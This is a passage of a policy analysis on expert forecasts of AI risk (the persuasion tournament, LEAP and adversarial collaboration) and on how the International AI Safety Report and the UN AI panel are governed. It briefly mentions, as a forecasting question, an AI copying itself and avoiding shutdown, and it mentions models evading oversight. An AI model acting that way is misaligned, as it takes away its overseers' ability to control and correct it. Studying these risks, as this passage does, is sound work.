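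Cooke's model weights experts by how well they answer test questions with known answers. Volcanologists can test one another on past eruptions, but nobody can draw up 20 questions about past losses of control over advanced AI, and this is the main obstacle to using the model on AI catastrophe. Analysts could instead ask about benchmark scores or company revenue, but they would be assuming that someone who predicts those well also judges catastrophes well. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a link among its forecasters and found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk. Weighting those forecasters by accuracy would therefore hardly have changed the group's estimate of the danger.

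### Why forty experts are not forty witnesses

Weighting experts correctly does not help if they all make the same mistake. The average of forty experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 is only about as accurate as the average of three independent experts. If each expert's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent answers has variance σ²/*n*, but a correlation of *r* between errors raises it to σ² (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

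| Correlation between errors | Independent experts that 40 are worth | Typical error of the average, as a share of one expert's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 78% |

Averaging experts' forecasts cancels the mistakes they make separately but not the ones they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the error of the average never falls below 55% of one expert's, however many people join the panel. If all 40 members of a panel learned about AI from the same papers and company announcements, they may agree closely and be wrong together, and their agreement will look just like that of people who are right.

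Nobody can measure *r* for catastrophe estimates, since that requires knowing the errors, but shared error can be seen on questions that have resolved. In the 2022 exercise, both groups gave low probabilities to the results AI later achieved on all four tests reported so far. Consulting more people of the same kind would not have corrected that.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate or existential risk. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another.

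Rose Hadshar describes a four-stage process that rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Participants worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. Because nobody could score forecasts about 2100 in time to pay participants for accuracy, the organisers rewarded them on such questions for predicting the other participants' answers.

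The median superforecaster's final estimate was a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined in the tournament as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI specialist gave 3%, about eight times as much. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 2.1% for superforecasters and 12% for AI specialists. Neither group changed its estimates much over months of argument with money at stake.

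Accounts of the tournament can omit this gap. Saeri and colleagues write that its forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly 3%, but that was the specialists' figure. A minister who heard only that figure would not learn that the people with the best forecasting records thought it far too high.

The resolved questions do not settle whether to believe the superforecasters or the domain experts. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Superforecasters did worse on AI, giving an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, compared with 24.6% from domain experts. This is some evidence in the domain experts' favour, but having expected faster progress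 does not show that they are right about extinction.

The superforecasters earned their reputation with much shorter forecasts. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. Nobody has tested whether this skill extends to forecasts 75 years ahead.

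### What the two sides disagreed about

The tournament's participants covered many subjects, so perhaps they had not argued about AI for long enough. To find out, the institute organised an adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) describes this as researchers with clashing models designing studies together to test their competing predictions.

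The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 participants, whom the organisers split into a "concerned" group and a sceptical group of 11 each. The concerned participants were all domain experts, and their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read each other's arguments, talked online and by video, and looked for events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

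Rosenberg and Karger (2025) report in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, published in *Risk Analysis*, that neither side changed its beliefs much. They present this result as evidence of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work, but they disagreed about what would follow. Sceptics started from how rarely anything threatens a whole species and how slowly the world usually changes. They expected people to stay involved in critical decisions and thought that an AI would need physical power as well as intelligence to kill everyone. Concerned participants saw machines more capable than people, with goals of their own, as something new, so they found little reassurance in the historical record.

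When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a major fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median forecast rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. Much of the disagreement between the groups was about how soon harm could occur and how severe it could be, rather than whether AI is dangerous.

Events before 2030 were unlikely to settle the disagreement. One of the best test questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The groups' answers implied that learning the outcome would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by about one point. Ministers should probably plan for experts to keep disagreeing over the next few years, even as new evidence arrives.

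An average is close to meaningless when groups are this far apart. The arithmetic mean of 20% and 0.12% is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. An organiser could defend either figure, but neither describes what anyone in the study believed. The study selected participants because they disagreed, and recruited the concerned group partly through the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Its results are therefore useful for understanding why informed people differ, but can't be used to estimate how many specialists hold each view.

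### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in the summer of 2025 and asks new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on 339 experts, including computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy specialists. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters also take part, some of whom earned their records in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

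Because LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, it can show whether individuals change their minds, which Grace's surveys cannot. In the first wave, panellists rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters answered again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These increases were small for a period of very fast progress, and about three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

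That eighth wave, from April and May 2026, also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

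The headline "Experts expect AGI in 2050" leaves out the condition. Someone who held the median expert's views would give AGI by 2050 a chance of 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and would reach 50% only in about 2057, if probability builds up evenly between the published dates. This conversion is rough because the medians come from different people's answers, but it shows that leaving out the condition makes the date several years earlier.

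Panellists were also predicting a vote, which affects what their answers mean. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises this problem with an earlier question, which asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would describe AI progress as rapid. The published report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A panellist who was quite sure that progress would be slow, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20%. The report's wording would wrongly imply that this panellist gave rapid progress a 20% chance.

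In the ninth wave, experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people | 1% | 5% | 10% |

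*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 without a condition on the speed of progress. These are far lower than the Delphi study's 10% and above by 2030, but the Delphi scale counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. When LEAP asked about an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave 62% by 2050. The same panel can therefore put the chance of serious harm from AI by 2050 at 2% or 62%, depending on the definition, so a minister needs to know the definition even more than the number.

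Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If variation is measured as variance, the full spread is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own range, so an adviser who quotes only that range understates the uncertainty.

### Forecasts that events overtook

LEAP has existed for little more than a year, and some of its forecasts have already proved too low. In late 2025 its experts forecast the best score an AI would achieve on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially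 underestimating" progress.

The size of the forecasting miss is uncertain because the hard set was small. A comment on the institute's post says that it had only 15 problems, so the median expert was in effect expecting about two correct solutions in 2026 and five in 2030. A score of 33% on 15 problems is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three. Still, a level that the median expert expected in five years arrived within weeks.

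The other case concerns time horizons. METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people need to complete various software tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed four times in five. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

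On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast for December and covered more than 80% of the rise that the median expert had expected over eight months. The survey stayed open for three more days, so a few panellists may have known about the result when they answered. The result was still below the experts' forecast, but more than seven months remained.

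One reading is that experts systematically underestimate AI and that their later dates are also too late. The misses are in the same direction as those from the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to what AI achieved on four tests. If the four results had been independent, the chance of all of them would have been about 1 in 32,000. They were not, because the same improvements in models contributed to all four, but a forecaster who is surprised four times in one direction should still revise their forecasts. The superforecasters were not simply too cautious about technology in general, since in the same tournament they expected direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide in 2024 as it did.

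If AI were advancing twice as fast as the panel assumes, the 24 years from 2026 to its median date of 2050 would become 12, moving that date to 2038. The risk estimates would also rise, since the panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 five times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress.

The opposing view is that the panel's benchmark forecasts are a poor guide to its other forecasts. A model can master programming puzzles years before it can do the whole job of a lawyer or a hospital manager, and LEAP's definition of AGI requires it to do every such job. Panellists could therefore be badly wrong about test scores but right that reliability, cost and slow adoption will hold AGI back. Some other forecasters have predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared one group's median forecasts with the results. The group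 expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. Its forecast for a test of computer use was about 13 points too low. Epoch AI judged the forecasts generally good and named only Cybench, a test of hacking skill, as an exception, because the group's forecast was 20 points too low.

Economic results do not clearly favour the slower view. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that the 2025 forecasters were about right on benchmarks but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. Customers seem to have paid for AI sooner than expected, which is hard to dismiss as an artefact of testing. However, buying an AI system falls far short of replacing every professional with it.

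The evidence favours treating LEAP's benchmark forecasts as closer to a lower bound than a best guess, and its AGI dates as more likely to be too late than too early, but it does not justify subtracting a fixed number of years. Two striking misses are not a fair sample, because organisers write about surprises, and a median forecast should be too low about half the time. A better test will come when the panel's forecasts for the whole of 2026 resolve. These cover benchmark scores, the share of junior staff among new hires at large technology companies, data centre capacity and cybercrime losses reported to the FBI. If the panel is wrong only on benchmarks and accurate on the rest, the case for keeping its later dates will be much stronger.

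## Expert panels that write assessments for governments

LEAP's forecasts about 2026 can be checked against what happens, but assessment reports rarely can, because they consist mostly of judgements about existing evidence. An adviser deciding how far to trust a report therefore has to look at how it was produced, especially who chose the writers and who could change their text. The two international reports on AI differ on both points from each other and from the older panels on radiation and climate.

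### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments that met at Bletchley in November 2023 wanted a shared evidence base for decisions about general-purpose AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio to produce it and housed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedure in a short set of rules, which Bengio and the report's advisory panel agreed, according to the UK government (2025).

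The rules give most of the authority to the chair, who takes advice and then decides what the report covers, who writes it and how the final text reads. Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice during the preparation of each report and comments on drafts. The table shows how Bengio and colleagues filled these roles for the 2026 edition.

| Role | Who filled it | What they may do |
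|---|---|---|
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio | Decide the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording |
| Writing team | 33 people, mostly from universities, think tanks and non-profits | Draft the text and respond to comments |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 named countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Give technical feedback and ask for a dissenting view to appear in the report |
| Senior advisers | 24 researchers | Advise the writers and review the draft |
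| Outside organisations | 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups | Review the draft |
| Secretariat | Nine people at the AI Security Institute and five at Mila, a research institute that Bengio founded in Quebec | Recruit writers, collect the panel's comments, coordinate the edits |

Companies may comment on a draft but not decide its content, which is sensible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the 2026 draft. They know things about their models that the writers could not find out elsewhere, but they have an interest in seeing their products described more gently. The writers took up comments "where appropriate", and the published edition does not show which changes a company asked for.

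The civil society review was less external than its list of thirty organisations suggests, because five of them also employ members of the writing team: the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and colleagues can be severe critics.

### What "full discretion" means

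Bengio and colleagues state that the independent writing team, under the chair's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content. In practice, no government or company can insist on a change. The 33 writers do not have equal power, because the rules give the chair the last word. The chair can keep a paragraph even if a writer argues against it.

If a government's nominee objects to a sentence, such as one about models evading oversight, the chair and the secretariat first look for wording that the whole panel can accept. If they can't find any, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final draft, and a nominee who still objects can have the differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. A page without such a note shows only that nobody insisted on one, and some nominees may still disagree with the text.

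Governments nominated advisers to the first full International AI Safety Report but did not approve its findings, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the governments' views. Even Bommasani (2025), who helped write the first report, describes it in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* as endorsed by 30 nations. An adviser should avoid telling a minister that "30 governments agree" with anything in the report.

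The nominees to Bengio's panel vary considerably in how close they are to government. Canada chose its Chief Science Advisor, while Brazil and Chile chose academics. Members also agree to promote the findings in their own countries, so the panel helps distribute the report as well as review it.

A US Department of Commerce official sat on the panel for the first full report, but the United States is not among the 29 countries that Bengio and colleagues name in the second.

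The report also depends heavily on the UK. The British government owns the copyright, a British minister wrote one of the forewords, and most of the secretariat works for a British government institute. The UK has promised to provide the secretariat until participating countries agree on a long-term international home. None of this suggests British officials have altered a finding, but a future British government that lost interest could stop the report fairly easily by withdrawing its staff.

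The UK wrote the rules for the 2024 interim report and the full report that followed, and they call for a review before any further edition. A notice about Bengio's report was updated in July 2025, while the second edition was in preparation, but it still presented the same rules and recorded no revision to them. If the chair and the panel have changed the procedure since, they should publish the new version.

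### How the UN chose its panel

The UN panel began with an advisory body that the Secretary-General convened in 2023. The body's final report recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the terms. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes the negotiations as arduous.

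The United Nations then held an open call from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for 40 places. UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, reviewed the applications. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 candidates, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

For the safety report, governments choose the advisers and the chair chooses the writers. At the UN, governments instead appointed the writers from a list that the Secretary-General had drawn up. Anyone could apply without a government's backing, although the Secretary-General had to give due consideration to candidates whom member states had nominated.

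The resulting panel of 40 has 19 women and 21 men, from all five UN regions. The rules allow at most two members per country, so the United States and China have two each, even though their companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. A panel with ten Americans might know more about frontier models, but governments elsewhere would have less reason to trust it.

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and disclose their interests. They are UN "experts on mission", a legal status under which each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The secretariat supports the panel but does not direct its scientific work. The United Nations states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

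Governments could ask questions before publication. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026) thanks the co-chairs for briefing member states on 19 June, twelve days before the report came out. A briefing lets diplomats say what they want but gives them no power over the text.

Outside review was the weaker part of the UN panel's process. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to finish its preliminary report in time for a diplomatic meeting in Geneva on 6 July. It wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The panel describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, so much of that consultation is still to come. By contrast, companies, civil society and senior researchers reviewed a draft of the safety report before it was published.

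### Why the United States objected

The United States let the resolution creating the panel pass without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and European allies of the United States voted in favour. Another 72 of the 193 member states took no part.

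According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the American representative cited sovereignty in registering a "strong objection" to the panel "as currently constituted". She called the panel and the associated Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on core missions such as peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Euronews reports that the representative, Lauren Lovelace, also said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She objected to attempts to regulate or stifle technologies that she said would decide economic and strategic competition this century.

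Neither this panel nor the Global Dialogue can set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, so her argument would apply better to a regulator. But her worry has some basis, because climate assessments supplied the evidence for the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. A government that wants no international rules on AI has reason to oppose a body whose findings might support them.

The two Americans on the panel, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, represent only themselves, so they cannot make up for their government's absence. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If the US government ignores the panel, the panel's reports will have little official influence on the government best placed to act on them. Other governments can still use the findings, and many have few alternatives.

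### What government approval gains and costs

Governments find it harder to disown a scientific text they have approved, but the approval process also gives them a chance to weaken it. The climate panel seeks government approval despite this risk, while both AI bodies have so far chosen not to.

| | UN radiation committee | Climate panel (IPCC) | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
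| Who picks the experts | 31 member states | A bureau of experts, from nominations by governments and organisations | The chair picks the writers; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who has the final say on the text | The committee | Governments approve the summary line by line; scientists can veto changes | The chair | The panel |
| Who supports the work | UN regular budget | UN agencies and voluntary contributions | The UK and Mila provide the secretariat | UN staff, three governments and a private fund |
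| How often it reports in full | Varies by subject | Every five to seven years | About once a year | Once a year |

The radiation committee leaves safety standards to other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues point out that it also can't consider costs, benefits or policy options. Only 31 states can take part. The committee's stability has made it slow to take up new questions.

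The climate panel has a far broader scope and involves 195 governments. Bommasani describes its process. Authors work in three groups, on the physical science, the impacts and the ways of limiting climate change. They settle differences by discussion instead of voting, and their drafts go through several rounds of external review. Government delegates then review the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They can negotiate over emphasis and wording, but the scientists can refuse any change that misrepresents the evidence.

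The benefit of government approval is political commitment. Once governments have approved the summary, their negotiators should not reopen its content in UN climate talks, and Bommasani cites research that describes the text as having a "perceived binding force". Neither AI report has a similar commitment from governments, so a government that dislikes a finding can correctly say that it never agreed to it.

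Approval takes time because so many governments can object. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance that none objected would be 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 14%, and delegates would have to discuss roughly six sentences in every seven. Real governments object in blocs and care about some sentences far more than others, but the calculation shows why even a cooperative meeting is slow. AI reports have little time for this. The first full report was published only eight weeks after writing ended, and Bengio still had to add a note about new test results.

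Government approval can also reduce a panel's independence, probably more for AI than for climate. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. If approval had to be unanimous, either could block a sentence about the companies on its own territory. The scientists' power to veto false sentences would not help much, because it would not stop a government from removing a true one it disliked.

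Seeking agreement may distort a report even when everyone acts in good faith. Bommasani describes a criticism that the climate panel's authors concentrate on expected outcomes, where they can agree on numbers, and play down extreme ones. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A summary that included only what 195 governments would accept might cover bias in hiring software at length but barely mention loss of control.

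For now, the case against approval is stronger. An annual report on a fast-moving subject would lose much of its value during a long negotiation, and the two governments with the most at stake would have the strongest reasons to obstruct it. If governments want more commitment, they could publish the scientists' report unchanged and then negotiate a short statement of the findings they accept. Readers could then see any differences between the two.

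### Whether the UN panel has shown its independence

A week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, argued that the panel had not shown its independence from industry, donors or states. They objected that it asks for trust without giving outsiders a way to check whether it deserves that trust.

They have a good case on industry. Members must disclose their interests, but the report contains no individual declarations. It lists members' countries but not their employers, although the UN says that some come from the private sector. Readers have to look up which of the 40 work for AI companies.

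The AI panel could borrow from how other scientific bodies handle conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The climate panel keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. In its public account of the AI panel, the UN mentions neither public declarations nor a standing committee to review them, and it does not explain when a member with a conflict must step aside.

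The donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel does not give the amounts or conditions of the donations, or say which are money and which are help in kind. They also find it awkward that a panel warning about the concentration of AI power relies on three rich countries and a technology fortune. It is awkward, but no AI developer is among the donors, and publishing the agreements would answer most of the complaint.

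They recommend pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no donor's money pays for a particular output. Money from the UN's regular budget, which supports the radiation committee, would be steadier. However, the United States is the largest contributor to that budget and voted against the panel, so the panel, which now depends on friendly governments, would depend partly on a hostile one.

Their criticism is weakest on the role of states. They write that it is unclear whether governments filter the panel's findings as they do the climate panel's summaries, and that no document addresses the panel's independence from states. But the UN's rule against review or approval settles the first point, and the pledge that members take as experts on mission addresses part of the second. Governments can still influence the panel through the timetable, which they set, and through appointments. They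 will again decide who sits on the panel when members' three-year terms end in early 2029.

The secretariat deserves more attention than the vote because it sits in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy aims. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall, and the panel has a partial one. Three editing and drafting staff from the United Nations University report to the panel on substance, but they also share their work within the secretariat, so it sees the text as it develops. Another nine people from UN bodies served as rapporteurs, including three from UNESCO, which has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI. The panel does not explain what the rapporteurs did, so it is unclear whether they only took notes.

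Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and less to the harm and inequality that existing systems cause. They observe that these priorities match the research of some prominent members. They overstate the contrast a little, since the report has sections on human rights, children, culture, health and agriculture. But the report says only that it concentrates on some of the most pressing issues, without explaining how they were chosen, so an outsider cannot tell whether the priorities reflect a considered ranking or the interests of whoever argued hardest.

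The panel could adopt several of the proposed remedies without anyone's permission, beginning with a published method for assessing evidence and handling minority views. The proposal to keep records of its deliberations is a harder choice, because panel members would lose the anonymity that Delphi participants have. Members who expect officials at home to read the minutes may be more guarded, even if they have promised not to take instructions. Publishing the arguments without names would preserve most of the benefit.

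The critics disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. She has reason to want the panel to succeed, so the criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the UN.

### Yoshua Bengio's two posts

At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the UN panel elected two co-chairs: Bengio, who had published the second safety report a month earlier, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio can settle the wording of the safety report himself, but on the UN panel he is one of 40 members, and his job as co-chair is to facilitate the others' work.

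The panel had three months to write a report, and it benefited a good deal from his experience overseeing three earlier reports. He knows what evidence the other team has collected and what its reviewers criticized, so the panel can avoid repeating that work. He is also well placed to keep the panel and the other team from duplicating each other's work.

Governments risk depending on one person's judgement of what matters. Bengio has warned publicly about extinction, and both reports discuss loss of control at length. He may be right to emphasise it, but a sceptical minister can attribute the emphasis in both reports to him. A serious mistake or damaging dispute involving him would also hurt both bodies.

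Bengio also has a professional interest in the question as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer designs for AI. LawZero has a stronger case for support if governments believe that existing designs are dangerous. This is a reason for the panel to publish itemised declarations of interest, starting with those of its co-chairs. It does not justify discounting what he says, since many experts work on a problem because they think it is serious.

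The overlap extends to people who support the UN panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, contributed to the first full safety report. Lucia Velasco, who heads AI policy at the UN office that runs the secretariat, was on the writing team for the second report.

There are some checks on Bengio's influence. The UN panel has 39 other members. The safety report's senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share many of his concerns, and Thomas Dietterich, who criticised Grace's survey for exaggerating existential risk. Critics can therefore object to the draft, though the chair can overrule them.

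A simple improvement would be for other members of the UN panel to lead its work on loss of control and for the panel to publish who drafted each section. Appointing a new chair for the third safety report would be cleaner, because governments would then have two assessments under different leadership. The report would lose some continuity, but agreement between the two assessments would be more informative than it is now.

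### Other ways to divide the work

Before the UN panel existed, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued that no single body could do everything governments wanted. It proposed that the UN lead a broad assessment with wide political participation, to provide legitimacy, while a separate group led by independent scientists continued to report on the risks of advanced AI, to provide speed.

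The safety report and the UN panel have partly divided the subject between them. The safety report covers emerging risks from frontier AI systems, while the UN panel covers opportunities, rights, development and many other topics. But the UN panel's preliminary report also gives frontier systems a prominent place, so a small ministry now has to read two documents on the same danger and work out whether they differ.

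Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written at Oxford while governments were still negotiating, put the division inside one organisation. They were responding to a UN draft of March 2025 that had two committees, one of 40 advisers and one of 20 experts. Their version had three layers:

- A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, would approve the experts and the annual report.
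- A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write that report.
- Four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each would report on capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Up to three members of each group could have ties to industry.

The whole structure would have involved roughly 75 to 100 experts, about twice as many as the UN appointed. Morse and colleagues also wanted the UK AI Security Institute to help lead the group on capabilities and risks, so that the safety report and the UN's work could eventually merge.

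The proposal's most distinctive idea is that changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds majority of the council, or 27 of its 40 states, though any state could add a footnote of dissent. This is a clever way to avoid delay, because no single government could hold up the report, as one can when everyone must agree. The serious flaw is that 27 governments could rewrite a scientific finding over the experts' objections, and the proposal gives the experts no veto like the one climate scientists have. The General Assembly settled on a simpler design, with one panel of 40 individuals and no council to approve their text.

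Bommasani has a different complaint. He thinks that AI lacks any real means of forming a consensus about evidence, which he separates from producing and summarising it. In his view the safety report is the best available summary, but its writers describe agreement that already exists and have no time to create more. He wrote before the UN formed its panel and left it out of his comparison. He explains in a footnote that the panel's function was still unclear and, more importantly, that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardised its role.

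He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take on the task. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers in 2025. He suggests starting with a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates with surveys before and after. The first topics would be technical disagreements that hold up policy. For instance, the Biden administration required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers consider such a threshold useful, some consider it a poor guide to risk, and some would use it only alongside other measures.

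Bommasani responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by arguing that they can agree on how to investigate a question before they agree on the answer. He gives the example of openly released models. Experts dispute how dangerous these are, but many accept that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people can do with existing tools. A regulator could use even this modest consensus to decide what evidence to ask for.

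Bommasani is less convincing about industry. Companies help fund NeurIPS, employ some of its leaders and send many of its participants. He thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But those rules keep individual reviewers from judging a friend's work, and were not designed for a case in which much of the community depends on the companies whose products it is assessing.

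The conference's size would not make it representative either. NeurIPS authors are already in the sampling frame for Grace's surveys, and that frame leaves out most economists, lawyers and security specialists. A consensus among NeurIPS authors would be useful on whether a test measures hacking skill, but it would have no special authority on whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

The debates would be the cheapest part to try. NeurIPS could ask a random sample of participants about computing thresholds, have specialists debate the question in front of them, and ask again a month later. Publishing both sets of answers, with the reasons people gave for changing their minds, would show whether a conference can produce agreement.

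## Recording confidence and disagreement

When a panel agrees on a finding, it also has to record how firmly it agrees. The climate panel has given its authors guidance on this since 2000. It uses calibrated language, a fixed set of words for confidence or likelihood, each with a defined meaning or range of probability.

### The climate panel's scale

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to rate the evidence and the agreement behind each key finding. Evidence can be "limited", "medium" or "robust", depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Agreement can be "low", "medium" or "high". Authors combine the two into one of five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this step, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different levels.

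If the evidence is robust and agreement is high, the authors state a level of confidence or a probability. If only one is strong, they state a level of confidence when they can, and otherwise give the ratings for evidence and agreement, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". If both are weak, they give only the ratings. They must also write a "traceable account" in the chapter explaining how they reached the judgement, so readers can check the ratings.

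The note does not specify whether authors should rate agreement between scientists or between studies. In a field as young as AI, the two may differ a good deal, so an adviser who borrows the scale should state which one they mean.

Likelihood has its own scale because a person can be very confident about a middling probability, such as a fair coin's 50% chance of landing heads. Authors use likelihood terms when statistics, models or expert elicitation can support a probability. "About as likely as not" means 33–66%, and the note warns authors not to use it when they don't know the probability.

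Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to assign a confidence level when scientists understand a process poorly, but to give the evidence and agreement ratings and explain what the outcome depends on. Loss of control over future AI systems fits that description for now. A minister would learn more from "limited evidence, low agreement", with an explanation, than from "unlikely".

### How differently readers understand the terms

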